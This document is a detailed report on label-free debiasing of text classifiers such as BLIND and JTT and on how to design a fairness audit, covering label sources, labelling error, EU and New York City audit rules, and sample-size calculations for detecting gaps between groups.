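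These results are worse than those of ordinary training. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-group accuracies of 66.4% on birds and 47.4% on celebrities for ordinary classifiers that used no group labels at any stage. The two sets of results come from separate experiments, so differences in setup could account for a few points. Still, there is no sign that JTT helps on these tasks without group labels for tuning.

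Ghaznavi and colleagues propose a way to tune models without group labels. They use an existing model's predictions to split the validation data into two parts, so that the link between shortcut and task label differs as much as possible between them. They then split each part by task label and select the settings with the best accuracy on the worst of the resulting subsets. They hope that minority groups will be concentrated in one part, so that the worst subset can stand in for the worst group. Combined with their own retraining method, this worked on photographs, with worst-group accuracies of 88.4% on birds and 85.3% on celebrities.

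The split failed on text. In datasets with a strong shortcut, the minority's share differed by 28.7 points on average between the two parts. It differed by only 0.8 points in the rarer class of CivilComments, and by 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of the three classes of MultiNLI, so the parts were almost as mixed as random halves. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore mark both text datasets as outside the scope of the method. They argue that group membership does not help to predict the task label in these datasets, so the last layers of the model contain little information about it. Group and task label are linked in the tweets and biographies, so the method might work better there, but Ghaznavi and colleagues did not test it on either.

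Tuning a model with labels for one attribute can leave it biased on another. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two shortcuts, colour and style, and gave debiasing methods labels only for style. When colour was strongly linked to the task label, one method that retrains on groups balanced by style had a worst-group accuracy about 35% lower than with labels for both shortcuts. Their own method did better without any labels than with labels for style alone. By analogy, a text classifier tuned on gender labels could have a large performance gap between dialects that its developer never notices.

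BLIND's published results also benefited somewhat from group labels, because Orgad and Belinkov balanced their validation data by group before applying their accuracy rule. Balancing can change which model scores best. In an invented example, model A is right on 90% of the tweets that fit the dialect shortcut and 60% of the others, while the less biased model B is right on 78% and 74%. In balanced data, half of the tweets fit the shortcut, so A scores 75% and B scores 76%. If 70% of the tweets fit it, as in the training data, A scores 81% and B scores 76.8%. The rule then rejects B, because its accuracy is just under the minimum of 95% of the best model's.

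In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2024) extend BLIND by attaching a success detector to every layer of the main model, and they report that their method often outperforms methods that use group labels. They say they selected models without group-labelled validation data, by requiring 98% of the best accuracy. But they also say they chose the number of training rounds with a criterion that balances accuracy against fairness. Orgad and Belinkov describe this criterion as using measured bias, which needs group labels. Anyone applying such a method to unlabelled data would need to know which of these rules produced the published results.

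### Measures of bias that disagree

BLIND did reduce bias on biographies according to two other measures. The correlation between each occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.81 to 0.69 with BERT. The other measure, *sufficiency*, compares how reliable a given prediction is for each group, for instance whether women and men classified as surgeons are equally likely to be surgeons. It fell from 1.56 to 1.10, where zero means no difference.

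These results could occur even if the RMS TPR gap had not changed. Suppose women make up 15%, 50% and 90% of three invented occupations, with gaps of −12, 0 and +12 points. If debiasing changes the gaps to −12, +12 and 0, their correlation with the share of women falls from nearly 1 to 0.47, but the RMS TPR gap stays at 9.8 points. The errors follow the stereotype less closely but are just as unequal. Whether this is progress depends on the use. It may be for a recruiter worried about making male occupations even more male, but women in the first occupation still face the same 12-point gap.

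The variant of BLIND with group labels gives a more extreme example on tweets. With BERT, it reduced *independence*, which measures whether a model makes each prediction equally often for both groups, from 0.045 to 0.000. The model is unbiased by this measure, but its RMS TPR gap was still 12.4 points. In balanced test data, two dialects can receive equal shares of positive predictions despite such a gap only if the TPR gaps for positive and negative tweets favour the same dialect. The model was therefore about 12 points more accurate on one dialect than on the other, although it had apparently stopped using dialect to guess the sentiment. Its *precision gap*, the difference between groups in how often a prediction is correct, rose from 18.9 to 23.3 points, summed over the two sentiments.

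Independence can also be the wrong goal. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which studies models that assess applicants, points out that if the women in a pool are on average better qualified than the men, forcing equal rates of positive predictions penalises the women.

Orgad and Belinkov report several bias measures because their earlier work found that measures respond differently to the same debiasing method. This is good practice for researchers, but it also lets a company publicize only the most favourable result. With BERT on biographies, BLIND reduced sufficiency bias by 30% but did not reduce the RMS TPR gap at all, and a company could truthfully announce the first result without mentioning the second. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the measure before looking at the results.

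### Bias that is hidden rather than removed

Some debiasing methods remove the most visible sign of bias and leave the rest. The best-known example concerns word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Early methods debiased them by removing the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she". Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", so by that test the bias was gone. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that stereotypically female words such as "nurse" still lay close together, as did stereotypically male ones, and that a classifier could still learn to tell the two groups apart.

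Debiasing methods for text classifiers have had the same problem. In adversarial training, a second model tries to predict the group from the main model's representation, and the main model is trained to make it fail. According to Orgad and Belinkov, Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier of the same design could often still predict the group after such training. The second model's failure therefore did not show that the information had been removed.

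According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, models trained on application materials with signs of gender removed can still reproduce bias. The bias then comes from the task labels, which record earlier human decisions. If the people who made those decisions underrated women, a model can learn to do the same from the remaining text. A TPR gap may not reveal this, because under those labels, rejecting a qualified woman whom they rejected counts as correct.

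Testing whether a person's demographic group can be predicted from a model's representations is useful, but it cannot replace measuring the performance gap between groups. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024), which presents another label-free method, judges debiasing by how well a classifier can predict gender, dialect or age from the representations. For gender and dialect, the ideal score is 50%, the level of guessing. However, a better score may not mean a smaller gap. In BLIND's results on biographies, stronger settings made gender harder to extract from BERT's representations, but the chosen model's RMS TPR gap was no smaller than that of ordinary training.

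### Does debiasing create false confidence?

Orgad and Belinkov's warning about false confidence is partly a psychological claim that people trust a system more than they should once they hear it has been debiased. The studies below are relevant, but none tests that claim directly.

In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), participants were asked to imagine an AI financial adviser in their banking app. They first read that users' balances grew by 20% a year on average, compared with 10% for other customers, and then learned how the adviser performed for different groups. Unequal results lowered trust even among people in the group that did better. This suggests that people care about gaps when they can see them, but if nobody has measured the gap, users see only the favourable average.

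In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), experts helped generate data for groups that a model's training data covered poorly, and their trust in the system rose afterwards. They had good reason for this trust, because the researchers showed them how well the model performed for each group. A customer who reads the word "debiased" in a product description does not have this information and might react differently.

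*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied people who made decisions with help from a biased model. When the model used gender directly, people who generally trusted AI noticed the bias as often as others did. When it used a feature that merely correlates with gender, they were less likely to consider the model unfair. Residual bias in a debiased text classifier probably resembles the second case, because the obvious cues are the easiest to remove. But the effects of general trust varied across the study's analyses, so it is only weak evidence that people who trust AI would overlook residual bias.

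To measure how calling a model "debiased" affects people's judgment of it, an experiment could show everyone the same model and results but tell only half of them that it had been debiased. Until someone runs such an experiment, the size of the effect is a guess. The argument for auditing does not depend on this effect, because even a cautious developer cannot tell a successful run of BLIND from a failed one without group labels.

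### Is imperfect debiasing still better than none?

A small reduction in bias can be worthwhile, since a label-free method takes little effort to apply and a gap of 24 points is better than one of 26.7. Orgad and Belinkov add that BLIND may reduce biases that nobody has identified, which a method aimed at gender or dialect would miss. These benefits justify using the method if the gap really shrinks, the drawbacks are small and people use the model in the same way as before, but any of these conditions can fail.

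Debiasing does not always shrink the gap, as the results for biographies and for JTT without group labels show. It can also make the model less accurate. With BERT on biographies, BLIND raised the error rate from 13.6% to 17.4%, so the model misclassified 28% more people, but the RMS TPR gap stayed the same. Simpler methods sometimes work as well or better. On biographies, deleting names and pronouns reduced the gap more and barely lowered accuracy, and on CivilComments, balancing the task labels did about as well as a method with full group labels.

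Debiasing can also make other biases worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten language models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. The methods work on models that are already trained, for example by changing the prompt or editing the model's internal activity. Reducing one kind of bias often affected the others, and every method could make a model more biased or less coherent overall. Larger models kept more of their general language ability. Unlike the tests of BLIND, the study used methods that target a named bias and a benchmark that measures preferences for stereotyped sentences instead of classification errors. It still shows that an improvement on one attribute is no evidence about the rest. Testing whether BLIND also reduces unidentified biases would require labels for each of the groups in question.

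Debiasing may change how people use a model. On tweets, BLIND reduced the gap by about 10%. If the gap roughly measures the extra errors per tweet, using the debiased model on 11% more tweets would bring the total number of extra errors back to where it was. If a company would not have used the classifier without debiasing, the relevant comparison is between a model with a 24-point gap and no model.

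## How is a small audit set collected and labelled?

Suppose a recruitment company has debiased an occupation classifier with BLIND and wants to use it to search its users' profiles for job candidates. To find out whether the model still misses more women than men, the company could work in this order:

1. Name the people the model will serve (the company's users), the harm to check for (recruiters never see some qualified women) and the groups to compare (women and men).
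2. Choose the measure and the tolerance, for example a TPR gap of at most 5 points among surgeons, and write both down.
3. Draw the profiles.
4. Find out the occupation and gender of the person in each profile.
5. Keep the set away from everyone who trains or tunes the model, and test only the finished version.

The first two steps have to come before any results, so that the company cannot pick a flattering measure or occupation afterwards.

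### People, harm and tolerance

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to first define the target population, which is usually everyone the model will make predictions about. An auditor who cannot sample from that population at random should state the result only for the population sampled. For instance, an audit on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies would show how the model treats people who had a biography on the web between 2014 and 2018, and the company's users may write quite differently.

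The right measure depends on the harm the audit is checking for. The TPR gap suits a search tool because it compares, across groups, how often the model finds the people it should find. If the concern is that a toxic-comment filter deletes harmless comments by some groups more than others, the auditor should compare the share of each group's harmless comments that the filter deletes.

Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the unfairness of whatever the model will replace. If the company's current keyword search has a gap of 8 points, a tolerance of 8 points means "no worse than now". A company that promises its customers an improvement would need a lower tolerance.

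### Whose group is it?

A text can involve several people, and the group label has to describe the person who may be harmed. For a tweet this is usually the author, and for a reference letter it is the candidate, not the professor who wrote it. A toxicity filter can harm both the author of a deleted comment and the readers who see abuse that the filter missed. The CivilComments labels record which identities a comment mentions, so they can't be used to check whether a filter deletes comments by Black authors more often.

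The auditor also has to decide what kind of group matters. Wang and colleagues point out that dialect may be the most relevant category for a toxicity classifier's performance, while a legal audit may have to use the groups that the law protects. Sometimes the relevant group is the one other people perceive a person to belong to. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann report in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) that Airbnb has people label the race they perceive from users' names and photographs. This is reasonable for studying discrimination by hosts, who see the same names and photographs, but it would be a poor substitute for asking people how they identify.

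### Drawing the texts

A simple random sample contains very few examples of rare classes. A sample of 1,000 of the biographies would include three or four rappers. The auditor can instead draw a fixed number of texts at random from each class of interest, but this requires knowing each text's true class. Drawing from the biographies that the model labels "surgeon" would leave out every surgeon it missed, and the measured TPR would be 100% for both groups.

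Women may still be scarce within a class. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling at random within each group, but here nobody knows the groups yet. A proxy label can help to find the rare group, as long as the auditor then obtains a better label for every text drawn. (How to divide a fixed number of labels between the groups is a separate calculation.)

In the invented example below, a company has 10,000 surgeons' profiles and uses first names to flag those that probably belong to women. It samples 200 flagged and 200 unflagged profiles and asks each person their gender.

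| First name | Profiles | Drawn | Women among those drawn | Women the model recognised | Weight of each profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as female | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 96 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 8 | 45 |

The sample contains 170 women, whereas 400 profiles drawn at random would contain about 50. But women with flagged names are now heavily overrepresented. The raw TPR for women is 104/170, or 61.2%. To correct it, the auditor weights each profile by the number of profiles it stands for, which is 1,000/200 = 5 for flagged names and 9,000/200 = 45 for the rest:

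(96 × 5 + 8 × 45) / (160 × 5 + 10 × 45) = 840/1,250 = 67.2%

The auditor has to do the same for men before subtracting. After reweighting, ten women account for 36% of the total weight, so one different answer among them would move the estimate by 3.6 points. Leaving out the unflagged profiles would avoid this, but the audit would then cover only women whose first names the proxy flags.

The correction can be large. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested tools that guess race from names on 300 authors cited in political science journals, a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. A surname-based tool agreed with a human coder on 80.3% of the authors it labelled, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 89.5%. After weighting to represent all of the roughly 197,000 cited authors, the figures were 94.6% and 94.3%, so the language model's nine-point lead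 had come from the choice of sample.

### Where group labels come from

| Source | What it captures | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the person | Identity as the person reports it | People who do not answer |
| Statements in posts or profiles | What people choose to make public | People who never mention their group, or use words the search does not cover |
| Pronouns | Gender as the writer of the text refers to it | People in texts without gendered pronouns, and many non-binary people |
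| Names | The group most common among people with that name | People with rare or shared names, and anyone whose name is typical of another group |
| Dialect inferred from location | Similarity to the language of certain neighbourhoods | Group members who write in standard English |
| Annotators' guesses | How a text or profile strikes other people | People whose texts give few clues |

Researchers check other sources of demographic labels against what people say when asked directly, but asking people is expensive. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that covered 3,572 Twitter users still available in 2019. Only 3.6% of them, about 130 people, were Asian.

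Public self-descriptions are a cheaper source of labels. Wood-Doughty and colleagues searched Twitter profiles for words such as "black", "white" and "latina", then tried to filter out phrases like "black sheep". Of the profiles left after all the filters, 86.8% did state the user's race or ethnicity. The search left out smaller groups, such as Native Americans, and people who gave only a country of origin.

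*Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) used rules to extract self-descriptions from online posts. The researchers then read the matching posts of 100 users and agreed with the rules on 96% of the ages, 94% of the genders and 78% of the religions, though they could not know the true values either. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) relied on tags such as "F26" that users put next to "I" or "my". Fewer than 1% of the users with such information had tags that might refer to another gender, and the researchers excluded them because there were so few.

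Pronouns are a convenient way to label gender in biographies, but they are less dependable when the writer did not know the person. Imana and colleagues report that LinkedIn infers gender partly from pronouns but does not disclose how. An auditor who uses pronouns can estimate how often the labels are wrong by asking some of the people described for their gender. If the model's developers delete pronouns from its input, the auditor should read them from the original text.

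Demographic labels inferred from names have the best-documented errors. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) compared the labels from several name-based tools with the self-reports of 19,924 scholars. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) puts overall error rates at 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool, and up to 100% for some subgroups. Pipal and colleagues add that the best gender tool was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and that every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

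Inferring labels from names works better in some settings. In *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022), gender inferred from first names matched the self-reported gender of 94% of surveyed public transport customers, but accuracy fell to an average of 87% for Black and Asian names. The researchers considered keeping only names with a confidence above 90%, but decided against it because this would have disproportionately removed women and riders of colour.

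Race is harder to infer. Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. A standard tool that uses only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as white. The best tool, which was trained on voter files and uses full names, correctly labelled 78.5% of voters across the four groups tested and 64.1% of Black voters. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that a method combining names and addresses identified 64.8% of Asian men in six US states but only 55.2% of Asian women, partly because some women take the surname of a husband of another race.

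The dialect labels that Blodgett and colleagues derived from neighbourhoods are harder to assess because their error rate depends on whether they are meant to indicate dialect or race. People who know the dialect need to check them for dialect, and self-reports are needed to check them for race. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a clear dialect, so an audit on those tweets provides little evidence about writers who mix dialects.

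Annotators often cannot tell a person's demographic group from text. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers guessed the author's gender for 300 reviews and could not agree on 55 of them. They judged only 18 authors to be "definitely male". All 35 reviews they attributed to women were by women, but these made up only about a fifth of the 168 reviews by women in the sample. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports systematic gender associations even in descriptions meant to be neutral. Annotators' guesses may therefore depend on details of the text that a classifier also uses.

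More information makes annotators more consistent. When Pipal and colleagues gave two coders access to public profiles, they agreed on the gender of 97.1% and the race of 86.7% of the people they could classify. But the main coder could not determine the race of 63 of the 300 authors, and two coders who agree can both be wrong.

For a small audit set, it seems best to use proxies to find people and self-reports to label them. Collecting a few hundred self-reports may be affordable even when labelling all the training data is not. If the auditor must also use a proxy for the labels, self-reports from a random part of the set can still show how often the proxy is wrong. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that this is the only way to estimate the error in a new setting.

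### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a model recognises 70% of 1,000 women and 80% of 1,000 men, and that 10% of the labels in each group are swapped at random. The people recorded as women are now 900 women and 100 men, and the reverse holds for those recorded as men:

- recorded women: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71%
- recorded men: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 8. More generally, random swaps multiply the gap by a + b − 1, where a is the share of people recorded as women who are women and b is the share of people recorded as men who are men. Here that is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

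The measured gap shrinks more when one group is rare. Among 1,000 surgeons with the same mix as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, 146 are women and 854 are men. If 10% of the labels are swapped, about 131 women and 85 men are recorded as women. Then a is 0.61 and b is 0.98, and the 16.5-point gap between male and female surgeons appears as 9.7 points, so labelling errors alone would bring it within a 10-point tolerance.

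This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to whether the model is right. When they are related, the gap can widen or narrow. If the model recognises 140 of 200 women and 160 of 200 men, the gap is again 10 points. In both cases below, 10 women and 10 men (5% of each group) have the wrong label.

| Who has the wrong label | Recorded women recognised | Recorded men recognised | Apparent gap |
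|---|---|---|---|
| Women the model missed and men it recognised | 150 / 200 | 150 / 200 | 0 points |
| Women the model recognised and men it missed | 130 / 200 | 170 / 200 | 20 points |

The second case is plausible when annotators guess gender from the text. If a female surgeon's biography resembles those of most male surgeons, the model may be more likely to classify her correctly as a surgeon, and annotators may be more likely to mistake her for a man.

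Studies have found that labels inferred from names can understate or overstate disparities between groups. Among the North Carolina voters Pipal and colleagues studied, 73.3% of Black and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When the researchers labelled each voter with the race a tool rated most likely, the gap was understated by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Imana and colleagues likewise show that an audit of online advertising can miss a real difference if it ignores errors in inferred labels. They also summarize a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues, in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities but could still help detect their direction.

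Dasanaike's results show how labelling errors can be correlated with the outcome. Surname-based methods tend to miss Asian women who share a surname with a partner of another race, and these women differ politically from other Asian women. One statistical method corrects for uncertain labels but assumes that surnames are otherwise unrelated to politics. It nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in partisanship among Asian voters.

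### When only some people give a label

Even accurate labels can give the wrong gap if the people who provide them are unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues note that job applicants may withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other one, for fear of discrimination. The recruitment company may therefore lack labels from women surgeons, whom it especially needs in its audit set.

Suppose the model recognises 700 of 1,000 women surgeons and 800 of 1,000 men. Half of the men answer the company's question about gender, whether or not the model recognised them. Half of the recognised women also answer, but only 30% of the missed women do, perhaps because people with short profiles are both harder to classify and less active on the site. The company then has labels for 440 women, of whom the model recognised 350, or 79.5%, compared with 80% of the men who answered. The audit therefore measures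 a gap of half a point instead of 10 points, even though every label is correct.

The company can check for this problem without knowing the gender of the people who did not answer, because it has the model's output and the occupation for everyone it asked. In the example, the model recognised 80% of the people who answered and 71% of those who did not. This difference suggests that the respondents are not typical. Equal figures would be reassuring but not conclusive, because opposite patterns among women and men can cancel out.

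Automatic labellers cause the same problem when they leave people unlabelled. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only half of the voters and left out 75% of the Black voters. The true difference in average age between white and Black voters was 4.3 years, and the model's labels overstated it by 6 years. About 4.4 years of that error came from the missing labels, because the model tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. An auditor should report how many people have no label and try again to reach some of them by another method.

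### What the law allows

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias. A new Article 4a gives these providers the same permission and extends it to companies that merely use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The second group may rely on it only for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case the processing has to be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply on top of ordinary data protection law:

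- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
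- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

"Sensitive" here means the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include ethnic origin, religion and political opinions but not gender. The audit of surgeons could therefore proceed under the GDPR's ordinary rules, whereas an audit by race would need to rely on Article 4a. Article 4a permits processing but does not oblige anyone to disclose their race. For the second group of companies, it also states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

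The ban on access by other parties could complicate an independent audit. Article 4a does not define "other parties". A cautious company might have the outside auditor work within its own systems, or run the auditor's test itself and hand over only the totals.

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from each category of sex and race, and from each combination of the two, so they need group labels but no task labels. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use imputed or inferred demographic data, which rules out labels guessed from names. Employers with too little data can use other employers' records or test data, whose source they must explain.

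*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, says the auditor may leave out of the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still justify the omission and give the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. It must also state how many people's sex or race was unknown.

The 2% threshold does not separate groups large enough to measure from those that are too small. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, it would allow the auditor to leave out a category of 1,900 people. One of the rule's own examples has 168 applicants and includes a category of four men, or 2.4%. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives them the maximum ratio of 1.00 to the highest-scoring category. With one fewer above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The auditor of a text classifier should also report the numbers for a group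 this small, but cannot draw a conclusion from them.

### Locking the set away

The EU's amended AI Act also distinguishes between the two uses of held-out data, and an audit set counts as what it calls "testing data". As set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), testing data are used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market, while "validation data" are used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings.

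Label-free debiasing makes it easy to break this separation by accident. Because the training data need no group labels, a developer may train on every available text, including those in the audit set. The company should first remove the audit texts, near-copies of them, and other texts about the same people from the training data. It should also give the group labels to someone who does not work on the model, and record which version of the model that person tests and when.

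If the labels concern race or another special category, Article 4a may require the company to delete them before it builds its next version. It should therefore plan to collect new labels for later audits, using the same sampling procedure and question wording so that the results remain comparable.

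## How many labelled examples does it take to detect a gap?

The number of labelled examples needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. If a model is right on 90% of the texts from one group and 80% of those from another, about 200 labelled examples per group are usually enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the auditor needs nearly 4,000 per group. Rare groups and rare classes can multiply these numbers by ten or more.

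### The calculation for two groups

Score each example 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true accuracy on a group is p, the variance of one score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The first term comes from the scores of 1 and the second from the scores of 0. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the variances of two separate groups add up. With n examples from each group, the measured gap therefore has a *standard error*, or typical distance from the true gap, of

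√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

For accuracies of 90% and 80% and 196 examples per group, this is √((0.09 + 0.16) / 196), or 3.57 points.

A sample will usually show a gap of a few points even when the model has none, so the auditor needs a threshold that gaps due to chance rarely exceed. The *significance level* is the probability that the measured gap exceeds the threshold when the model has no gap, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Measured gaps approximately follow a normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre. The threshold here is 1.96 × 3.57, or 7 points in either direction.

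Now suppose the true gap is 10 points. Measured gaps then scatter around 10, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. That point is 10 − 0.84 × 3.57, which is again 7 points. The test therefore has a power of 80%. In general, the true gap d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide, which gives

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The table gives approximate numbers of examples per group for 80% power at the 5% level.

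| True gap | Better group at 90% | Better group at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 59 | 90 |
| 10 points | 196 | 353 |
| 5 points | 683 | 1,374 |
| 2 points | 3,840 | 8,390 |
| 1 point | 14,750 | 33,270 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labelled examples needed. Accuracies near 50% require the most examples, because p(1 − p) is largest there. An auditor who doesn't know the model's accuracy can assume that worst case, which requires 3.92 / d² examples per group, or 392 for a gap of 10 points (d = 0.1).

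A power of 80% means that one audit in five misses a gap of the stated size. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more examples. The formula slightly underestimates the number of examples needed, because it uses the same standard error whether or not a gap exists. A common textbook version that uses a separate standard error for each case gives 199 instead of 196.

### Adding a tolerance and unequal groups

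Singh and colleagues give a more general formula for the total number of examples:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [σ₁² / w + σ₂² / (1 − w)] / (τ − tolerance)²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above, σ² is the variance of one example in each group, w is the share of examples from the first group, and τ (tau) is the gap the auditor wants to detect. With equal groups and a tolerance of zero, the result is twice the per-group number in the table.

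A tolerance can make an audit much more expensive. With accuracies of 90% and 80% and a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor has to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 5. The relevant distance is halved, so the audit takes 785 examples per group instead of 196. (Showing that a gap is smaller than the tolerance is a different test with its own sample size.)

Singh and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which checks only whether the disadvantaged group does worse by more than the tolerance, but they use 1.96, the value for a two-sided test. A model whose gap exactly equals the tolerance therefore has a 2.5% chance of failing, not 5%. An auditor who accepts 5% can use 1.64 instead and needs about a fifth fewer examples, 538 per group rather than 683 for a 5-point gap. However, the auditor must choose which group the model might disadvantage before seeing any results, and can't test for a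 gap in the other direction.

The formula also shows how to divide the examples between the groups. The total is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its standard deviation, σ:

w = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

For accuracies of 90% and 85%, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.357, so 46% of the examples should come from the first group and 54% from the second. The total is then 1,356, only ten fewer than with equal groups. The reduction is larger when one group's accuracy is close to 100%. For accuracies of 99% and 90%, the best split needs about 20% fewer examples than an equal one.

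This assumes that every example costs the same. If examples from one group cost more because the group is harder to find, survey statisticians make each group's sample size proportional to its σ divided by the square root of its cost per example. Suppose the two groups have equal variances, but an example from the rarer one costs nine times as much. The cheapest design for a given precision then takes three examples from the common group for each one from the rarer group, and costs 20% less than a design with equal group sizes.

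The auditor needs a rough estimate of both accuracies beforehand. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. They warn that adapting the main study to the pilot's results may bias the measured gap, and recommend a method that pools the estimates from the two studies.

### Rare groups and rare classes

Random sampling is wasteful when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the texts, and the model is right on 85% of that group's texts and 90% of the others. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes a random sample of about 4,320 texts, of which about 430 come from the small group. If the groups were equal in size, about 1,370 texts would be enough. Adding more texts from the large group would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of them, the auditor would still need 400 from the small group.

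Some groups are too small for an audit to detect any gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a resolution limit. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, an auditor can't establish that it disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if it rejects every one of them. At that rate, 35 rejections in a row happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and the chance is higher for smaller groups. Ferrara and colleagues use the normal approximation only when each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions.

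A gap in true positive rate (TPR) is harder to detect than a gap in accuracy, because TPR is calculated only from examples that belong to the class. If 10% of the texts belong to the class, a random sample has to be ten times as large, or 13,700 texts instead of 1,370. Singh and colleagues account for this by dividing the variance by the class's share of the group. In their example, a model that predicts high incomes has a TPR of 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. Detecting this 11-point gap takes 1,379 people, but it would take only about 500 if they all had high incomes.

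Both problems affect the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. A copy of the dataset on the platform Hugging Face lists surgeons as 3.43% of the biographies. Since 14.6% of surgeons are women, only about one biography in 200 describes a female surgeon. The number of labels needed to detect the gap between TPRs of 71% and 54.5% depends on how the auditor draws the sample:

| How the auditor draws the sample | Biographies needed |
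|---|---|
| Equal numbers of female and male surgeons | 262 |
| Surgeons at random | 560 |
| Biographies at random | 16,300 |

Without task labels, someone has to read thousands of other biographies to find the surgeons.

Sample-size calculations for a TPR gap can mistakenly count everyone in a group instead of only the positive cases. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested *KAISEN*, an audit method, on synthetic medical data. They list a power of only 15% for detecting a 5-point gap with 1,000 patients per group, but the same row gives 4.6 points as the smallest detectable gap, which would put the power for a 5-point gap above 80%. The power figures fit a calculation that counts only the roughly 14% of patients who have the disease, whereas the detectable gaps seem to count everyone. They also write that 80% power requires about 8,000 patients per group, but their table gives 73% for that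 number. If 14% of patients have the disease, 80% power requires about 9,400 per group.

Real audits sometimes have very few positive cases to work with. *Same Model, Different People*, a 2026 study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, compares TPRs by race using 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. With groups of this size, a test has 80% power only if the gap is around 30 points or more.

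### When examples count for less than one

The formulas assume independent examples with equal weights and correct labels. Several tweets by the same author are not independent, since a model that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong. This increases the required sample by a factor called the *design effect*, which equals 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of texts per author and r is the correlation between results for the same author. With five tweets per author and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 tweets provide about as much information as 455 independent ones. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's social groups alike, applies the same correction to test questions built from shared templates. It includes a calculation, made before any model was run, of what the tests could detect.

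Unequal weights have a similar cost. In the invented example in which a company used first names to find female surgeons, 160 women had a weight of 5 and ten had a weight of 45. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted examples they are worth is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,250² / (160 × 5² + 10 × 45²) = 64

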